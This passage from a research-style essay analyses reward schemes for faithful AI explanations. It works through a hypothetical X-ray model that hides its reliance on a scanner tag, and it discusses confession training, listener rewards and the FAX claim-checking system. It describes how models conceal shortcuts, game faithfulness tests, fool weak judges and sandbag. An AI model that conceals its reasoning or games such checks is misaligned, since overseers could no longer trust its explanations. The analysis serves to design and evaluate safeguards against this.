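At the first hospital in the scanner-tag example, medical-sounding explanations lead to 90 correct decisions in 100, and honest ones lead to 84. The medical-sounding ones hide the tag in the 30 cases where the AI relies on it, so they score 0.70 on faithfulness, while the honest ones score 1.0. If U is the share of correct decisions and F is the share of faithful explanations, the combined reward is

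r = U + wF

Honest explanations earn more when

0.84 + w > 0.90 + 0.70w, or w > 0.2

A weight of 0.2 treats five faithful explanations as worth one correct decision. Concealment at this hospital trades them at the same rate, since it gains six correct decisions by making 30 explanations false.

The threshold doesn't depend on the number of tag cases. In each one, hiding the AI's reliance on the tag raises the chance of a correct decision from h, the reader's accuracy when she decides alone, to t, the AI's accuracy when it relies on the tag. It also loses the faithfulness reward, w. Honesty therefore earns more when w > t − h, which is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 here. The less accurate the reader is on her own, the larger the weight has to be. The doctors naming skin conditions were right 11.5% of the time without AI, so the weight would have to exceed 0.785 for honesty to earn more than hiding a shortcut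 that is right 90% of the time.

Including training cases from the second hospital, where the tag is misleading, lowers the threshold. If these cases make up a share x of the training set, honest explanations earn more reward when w > 0.2 − 0.4x. With a quarter of the cases from that hospital, the threshold is 0.1.

A developer who doesn't know about the tag can't calculate any of this and has to guess how much weight to give faithfulness. A high weight protects against concealment but makes usefulness count for less. With a weight of 2, five more points of faithfulness count as much as ten more points of accuracy.

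### Making honesty cheaper

Honest explanations do badly at the first hospital because they give the reader a reason to distrust the AI but no other evidence to base a decision on. Suppose a third kind of explanation names the tag and also points to evidence in the image: "I relied mainly on the scanner tag. Separately, the lower left lung has a shadow that suggests pneumonia." The second sentence supports the diagnosis without claiming to describe how the AI reached it, so the explanation still scores 1.0 on faithfulness. If checking such evidence lets the reader decide 26 of the 30 tag cases correctly instead of 21, she makes 89 correct decisions in total.

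| Explanations | U | F | Reward, w = 0 | Reward, w = 0.1 | Reward, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-sounding | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| Honest | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| Honest, with image evidence | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

The explanations with image evidence beat the plain honest ones at every weight. They beat the medical-sounding ones when

0.89 + w > 0.90 + 0.70w, or w > 0.033

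The threshold is low because the weight only has to make up the difference between the reader's accuracy and the AI's. The reader is now right in 26 of 30 tag cases, or about 0.867, which is only 0.033 below the AI's accuracy. So a developer unsure what weight to choose might gain more by helping the model find checkable evidence than by adjusting the weight.

But the figure of 26 is an assumption. An AI may rely on a tag because the lungs show little, and then it has no good evidence to point to. A model rewarded for offering evidence anyway might describe a shadow that isn't there, which would mislead readers who can't judge the image themselves.

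### Requiring a pass

Under a pass-or-nothing rule, an explanation earns 1 if the reader decides correctly and the explanation passes a faithfulness test, and 0 otherwise. Let m be the probability that the test misses a false explanation, and assume that honest explanations always pass. In a tag case, an honest explanation earns 0.7 on average and a concealing one earns 0.9m. Concealment pays only if

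0.9m > 0.7, or m > 0.78

So a test that catches a quarter of false explanations is enough here for honest explanations to earn a higher reward. With the same test, adding the scores would achieve this only with a weight above 0.2/(1 − m), or 0.8, because the medical-sounding explanations would get credit for most of their false reports. When the honest explanations include image evidence, concealment earns a higher reward under the pass-or-nothing rule only if the test misses more than 96% of false reports.

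These figures make the rule look better than it is, because a test misses some kinds of false explanation more often than others. Suppose it misses 30% of them overall but 85% of those that mention the outline of the heart. An explanation of that kind gets an average reward of 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, which is more than an honest explanation gets, so training would make it more common. And if the developer never suspected the tag, the test may not check for it at all, in which case m would be close to 1.

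The test can also wrongly fail honest explanations. If it fails 40% of them, their average reward is only 0.42, and concealment is rewarded more than honesty once m exceeds 0.47.

The rule also does little to reward faithfulness on hard cases. When the reader decides wrongly, faithful and false explanations both earn nothing. Suppose readers are right 11.5% of the time on their own, and a shortcut is right 90% of the time. Concealing the shortcut would then earn more reward on average than revealing it if the test missed more than 13% of false reports. Mendi and Bent also gave their faithfulness bonus only for correct decisions.

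### What combined rewards have achieved

As of October 2026, no published work appears to train a model on both the accuracy of people's decisions and a test of faithfulness. Shu and colleagues rewarded only good decisions, and Cheah and colleagues rewarded only faithfulness. *ComplLLM* (2026) also trains a model to improve decisions, by finding information that complements an existing recommendation, and includes an experiment with people. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training improved faithfulness but left open whether the improvement helps people.

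The evidence on combined rewards therefore comes from experiments that used something else in place of usefulness. An early one, by Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, used plausibility. Their system classifies a text and highlights the words that mattered most. Training reduces

loss = task loss + a × faithfulness loss + b × plausibility loss

The task loss is low when the classification is right. The faithfulness loss is low when deleting the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence in its answer and keeping only those words leaves its confidence about the same. The plausibility loss is low when the highlights match words people marked. Chan and colleagues tried weights from 0.5 to 1.0.

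They combined accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility into one score, measuring each on a scale running from the worst method in the comparison to the best. Across five datasets, their best version beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9%. But the versions trained for all three qualities were only moderately faithful, despite their high plausibility and accuracy. A version trained without the faithfulness loss was the most plausible and the least faithful of the methods that used people's highlights.

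The faithfulness loss mainly changes the classifier, pushing it to depend on the words the system highlights. For X-rays, a similar method could make the AI rely on the lungs because people had marked them. That would remove the shortcut instead of disclosing it, as Ferreira and colleagues' repair mostly did. It would also lose any real information in the tag.

Adding scores worked less well in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded a model for reasoning that other models could follow. The researchers took the first quarter, half and three-quarters of each chain of thought, and had three "listener" models continue each portion to an answer. The model earned a point for each listener answer that matched its own, up to nine. The combined reward added three points if the model's answer was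 correct.

The table averages the results for one model, Qwen3-14B, over four sets of reasoning problems. "Cue mentioned" is the share of switched answers that the model attributed to the cue. "Reliance" runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model needs more of its chain of thought before it can answer correctly.

| Training | Correct answers | Cue mentioned | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 |
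| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| Both rewards added | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 |
| Both, trained separately | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 |
| Cue mentions only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 |

Training on the sum of the two rewards left the model slightly worse than before on both correct answers and cue mentions. These drops were small, and even smaller in a second model, so they may be due to chance. But the rewards seemed to interfere with each other, since the listener score rose slowly during training while the score for correct answers did not change. Sivakumaran and colleagues got better results by training for listener agreement first and then training for correct answers in a separate step that scored only the answer text.

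The last row shows how a faithfulness test can limit what training achieves. A model rewarded directly for mentioning cues did so far more often, but it became less accurate and relied less on its written reasoning. Rewarding listener agreement improved results on tests that the reward hadn't used, which is more convincing evidence of faithfulness. All these accuracy figures are for the model, though, and the effect on readers' decisions might be quite different.

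### An argument and a report with separate rewards

If a model writes its argument and its report as separate texts, an admission in the report doesn't have to lower the argument's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking was trained to follow its answer with a "confession". There, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

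In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong, and the labels could fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model listed the word-count requirement as an instruction it had not followed.

Across tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, the 4.4% is a share of all answers, not just those with violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess about a fifth of those violations.

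OpenAI also used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this might happen. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution, cheating earns more reward on average. But if a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, confessing earns more than denying as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. The judge probably will, because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated.

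That argument is strong for a rigged programming test but weaker for a scanner tag. A model can show a judge the line of code that cheats, but it has no comparable way to show that a tag influenced its diagnosis.

Barak and colleagues' later results fit this concern. A newer round of training made full confessions more common on most tests but less common on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. In most of the missed cases, the model reported giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. They also tested monitors, which are models that look for signs of influences such as a hint. In many cases, monitors that read confessions did worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. They point out that confessions were meant to reveal violations, not influences.

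A confession is therefore more about compliance than reasoning. In Math Book, where the prompt forbade using the solutions, an honest confession would have to mention them. If nobody told the X-ray system to ignore scanner tags, it broke no instruction by using them, so its confession need not mention them. Barak and colleagues similarly warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions that developers thought to ask. A developer could require the confession to list everything that influenced the answer, but scoring that list would again take a faithfulness test.

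Training a model to report honestly may also affect its answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's confessions and answers come from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training for honest confessions could in theory make the answers worse. Its own method trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model answers. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing weights, because the model can draw on the internal activity that produced the answer when it confesses, but they haven't measured how much this helps.

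Models do poorly at the related task of predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations in the abstract and asked models how they would behave. The models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they actually did, and they understated their harmful behaviour. Models may find it easier to describe an answer they have just given, so this result doesn't show that confessions are unreliable.

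An accurate report helps only the people who read it. If half the readers at the second hospital skip a report about the tag, the average number of correct decisions falls from 84 to 81. At the first hospital, skipping the report improves decisions, so a developer who measured decisions only there might conclude that the report is unhelpful and hide it.

When readers' decisions determine the argument's reward, the developer must also decide whether to show those readers the report. If they see only the argument, the model learns to write for people who don't know about the tag. If they see both texts, the model might learn to write arguments that persuade them to discount the report. Separate texts make most sense when they go to different people, for example when a doctor who can check the argument receives it and an auditor receives the report.

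### Translating evidence and checking the result

Checking can also take place after training, each time someone asks for an explanation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system called FAX, in which a language model explains the decisions of another model. It works in four steps:

1. Run tools that analyse the decision, such as one that ranks the features behind it, and draft an explanation from the results.
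2. Split the draft into separate claims and pick out those without solid evidence.
3. For each doubtful claim, change the input in a way that should change the decision if the claim is true, then run the explained model again.
4. Keep the claims that pass, remove or rewrite those that fail, and leave out or qualify those that remain uncertain.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on models that play Crafter, a game about survival and gathering resources. A draft explanation might be that the player made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can test this by removing the iron from the scene. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the explanation fails the test.

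Kim and colleagues tested FAX in 41 scenarios with three players they had trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. Another language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the player would do in altered scenes, and the researchers ran the player to check them. With FAX, 46% of the predictions came true, compared with 17% without the checking steps and 20% for the best alternative, a dashboard of raw results from the tools. When the model that wrote the explanations reconsidered its drafts without running any tests, 18% came true, so the improvement came from testing the claims rather than rewriting them. Every version written by a language model scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so readers could not have used fluency to tell which explanations led to better predictions.

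The size of the gain is less certain. FAX checks claims by altering the scene, and the researchers scored explanations the same way, which may inflate its score. Explanations that make only simple claims are also tested on easier predictions. On standard data about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the checks did not improve the score. FAX scored 0.70 with them and 0.71 without, while a language model with no tools scored 0.74.

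Kim and colleagues argue that when the data are familiar, a language model can guess the decisions from general knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the same problem for language models that stand in for readers, because their predictions can stay the same whatever the explanation contains. A faithfulness reward based on such a model's predictions might go to explanations the model never used.

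FAX would handle only half of the scanner-tag problem. If the draft attributed the diagnosis to a shadow, FAX could erase the shadow, find that the diagnosis stayed the same, and remove the claim. But the tag would appear in the final explanation only if a tool or the language model had already suggested it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a verification step whenever a language model puts technical evidence into words, because the model may exaggerate, omit or invent causes. Testing the claims in a draft catches invented causes much better than omitted ones.

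The checks also increase the text that the language model processes for each question from about 14,900 tokens (words or parts of words) to 38,700. Kim and colleagues did not test human readers, and they warn that people may become less careful if a system presents its explanations as verified.

A developer could try to add usefulness by using FAX to remove false claims, then rewarding the choice and wording of the remaining claims according to how well they help readers decide. This would rule out an invented shadow, but a true statement could still mislead readers if its wording suggested the wrong answer, as happened with some of the hints that Shu and colleagues studied.
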